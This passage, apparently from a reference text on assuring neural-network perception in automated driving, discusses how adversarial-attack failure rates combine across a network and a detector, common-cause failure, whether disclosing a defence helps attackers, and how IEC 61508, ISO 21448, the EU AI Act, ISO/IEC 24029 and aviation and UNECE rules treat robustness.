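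The third step may be sound, but it does not support the claim, which is about stickers. An assessor can find such steps by removing each step in turn and checking whether the argument becomes weaker. A safety case does not need evidence from all four groups, and including some from each for balance may only make the case longer.

The last step matters because an error by the sign reader does not necessarily cause an accident. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an assurance case that links evidence about a perception component to the safety of the whole vehicle. The paper evaluates the monitor on both safety and availability, the ability to complete the journey. A detector that stops the car too often could score well on safety alone.

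The 5% limit also needs a justification, which depends on how often attacks happen. If vandals have altered the sign in one of every 100,000 approaches to a junction, a 5% success rate means one unflagged error in two million approaches. But the errors would not be spread evenly, because a sticker that fools one car will probably fool many others of the same model. A single busy junction could therefore account for most of the errors.

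### When two layers fail together

Suppose the network gives a wrong answer on 25% of attacked inputs and the detector misses 10% of attacked inputs. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.5%, which is within the 5% limit. But this is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the detector is equally likely to miss attacks that fool the network and attacks that don't.

Of 1,000 attacked inputs, the network gets 250 wrong and the detector misses 100. These two figures alone do not determine how many inputs the network gets wrong and the detector also misses.

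| How the failures overlap | Wrong and unflagged | Share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0% |
| As if independent | 25 | 2.5% |
| Completely | 100 | 10% |

In the worst case, the network misclassifies every attack that the detector misses. The combined failure rate is then 10%, twice the limit, even though each component's own failure rate is unchanged.

An assessor should therefore ask which inputs the miss rate covers. Some researchers, including Xu and colleagues in their work on feature squeezing, measure detection only on attacks that have already fooled the network. If the 10% miss rate was measured this way, 2.5% is correct for the tested attack without assuming independence.

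Even the 10% ceiling holds only while the two rates stay fixed, and an adaptive attacker can change them. By putting more effort into evading the detector, the attacker might fool the network on 220 inputs instead of 250 but get 180 of them past the detector, for a combined failure rate of 18%. If allowed changes can make the network fail on at most 25% of inputs, the combined rate can't exceed 25% either, because the detector never changes a correct answer into a wrong one. At a combined rate of 25%, the detector would give no protection.

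Measuring the combined rate directly is safer. The tester attacks both components together and counts the wrong answers that raise no alarm. If an attack produces 25 of these in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% confidence range for its success rate is roughly 1.6% to 3.7%, which would be within the limit. The range applies only to that attack, so the tester still has to look for stronger ones.

Errors in repeated readings of the same sign are also not independent. If a car examined ten frames and each had an independent 25% chance of error, all ten would be wrong about once in a million approaches. But the same sticker is in every frame, so the true rate could be close to 25%.

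Safety engineers call this problem common-cause failure, meaning that one event makes several components fail at once. Zhang and Li note that developers often combine networks of similar design to improve accuracy, and warn that one sensor fault could make all of them wrong. None of the 83 papers they reviewed offered a way to identify or prevent such failures. Adversarial examples cause the same problem because they transfer between networks. In the test described earlier, an attack made through one purifier worked on most pictures against every other purifier. A second layer helps most when it uses different information, such as a stored map, which a sticker cannot alter.

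### Whether to disclose a defence

A safety case describes the defences in detail, which could help an attacker who obtains it. Fenaux and colleagues studied the narrower question of whether revealing only that a network has some defence harms the defender. The attackers in their study cannot see or query the target network, so they build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that these also fool the target. The study covered nine attacks and 181 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

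Attacks generally worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM. These rates include errors the networks also make on unaltered pictures.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

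In this model, a defender who announces a defence faces attacks from a defended substitute and has an error rate of 36.41%. A secretive defender can lower this to 36.07%, whichever substitute the attacker picks, by using an undefended network 21.5% of the time. Announcing the defence therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. It raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the increase was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

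These losses are small, and they depend on the model's requirement that an open defender commit to one type of network. A defender who published the odds but kept each choice secret would lose nothing, because the 36.07% figure holds even if the attacker knows the odds. Using an undefended network a fifth of the time would also be reckless if an attacker might obtain its weights, since undefended networks have almost no accuracy under white-box attacks.

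The model also leaves out the main benefit of disclosure, which is that outsiders can find flaws. Independent testers broke most of the defences described in this reference by studying published code or descriptions. A developer who wants to keep details from the public can still give an assessor full access in confidence.

In the study, the best attack from undefended substitutes raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 networks by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack from defended substitutes raised it by 17.19. The defended substitute's degree of robustness made little difference. Attackers can freely download defended networks, so a transfer test that uses only undefended substitutes can make a defended network look much safer than it is.

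### The survey's mapping to safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. It predates modern neural networks, and Zhang and Li consider the edition they used inapplicable to such networks because it does not recommend AI techniques. They therefore used the standard's list of desirable software properties to see which ones research had addressed. The 17 robustness papers fall under three of these properties.

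| Property | Phase | Papers | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from intrinsic design faults | Software design | 10 | methods limited to some models or tasks, some not immune to adaptive attacks, little on other kinds of attack |
| Completeness | Module testing | 2 | no comprehensive criteria for how much testing is enough |
| Correctness | Module testing | 7 | methods fail when the adversarial examples vary, or work only for certain networks or tasks |

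The counts add up to 19 because Carlini and Wagner's paper on attacks and one of the two adversarial training papers each appear twice.

Some of the survey's classifications are doubtful. It puts feature squeezing and the detector subnetwork under freedom from design faults, but a detector leaves the fault in the network and is meant to catch its effects. The survey defines fault tolerance to include detecting failures and limiting their impact, so detectors are closer to that category. Feinman and colleagues' detector has the same purpose, but the survey puts it under correctness of testing.

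None of the 17 papers is classified under the standard's final software verification phase or the phase that combines software with hardware, so they give a developer nothing to use for either. Zhang and Li warn that resistance to adversarial examples does not show that a network is free of design faults, since it may still fail when an ordinary signal becomes noisy. They also found no work on precisely defined test configurations, which other testers would need to repeat a result.

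They also matched the five themes to ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 specification for hazards that arise when a vehicle's system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Robustness corresponds to the "analysis of triggering events", the conditions that set off unsafe behaviour. The match is loose because a low sun or a faded sign can trigger an error without any attacker, while all four groups of robustness research deal with deliberate changes. The 2019 specification also covered only the lower levels of automation, at which a person still drives or supervises. A full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in 2022.

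### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many safety components and some uses of biometrics. Paragraph 5 of the robustness provision, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and it names adversarial examples. Adversarial training and most mitigation methods count as prevention, detectors as detection, and a fallback such as slowing the car as a response. None of the listed verbs describes work on understanding adversarial examples, but a developer needs the attacks and measurements from that work to show that the other measures are effective.

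The Act uses "robustness" differently from most of the research in this reference. Paragraph 4 links it to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates adversarial causes of changed outputs from natural ones, such as data that differ from the training data. A supplier's statement that a system "meets the robustness requirement" may therefore not cover attacks.

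Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. A draft European standard, iTeh's *prEN 18282*, covers cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but its published scope mostly repeats paragraph 5 of the article.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety laws.

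The sign reader in a car is an exception because, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, Article 15 does not apply directly to products under a separate list of laws, which includes those on vehicle approval. Its requirements can reach those products only when lawmakers take them into account in sector rules. The amendment also lets some other systems count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. An assessor would still need attack results to judge how robust such a system is.

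The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks rather than legal duties. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including the kinds of proof described in the previous section. The series can help a developer produce evidence for Article 15, but it does not set a required level of robustness either.

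### Aviation and road-vehicle rules in 2025 and 2026

Aviation's rules for AI are still in development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects, along with a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect cyber threats after deployment. These questions suit a safety case because they can't be answered with a robust accuracy figure alone.

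EASA's wider guidance was also still a proposal in mid-2026. The third issue of its AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a separate industry standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

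Rules for driverless cars have developed faster. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both rely on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

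The technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, and monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This lets manufacturers present the kind of evidence in the sign-reader sketch, but where there is no fixed pass mark, the assessor has to judge whether the list of threats is complete and whether the attacks were strong enough.
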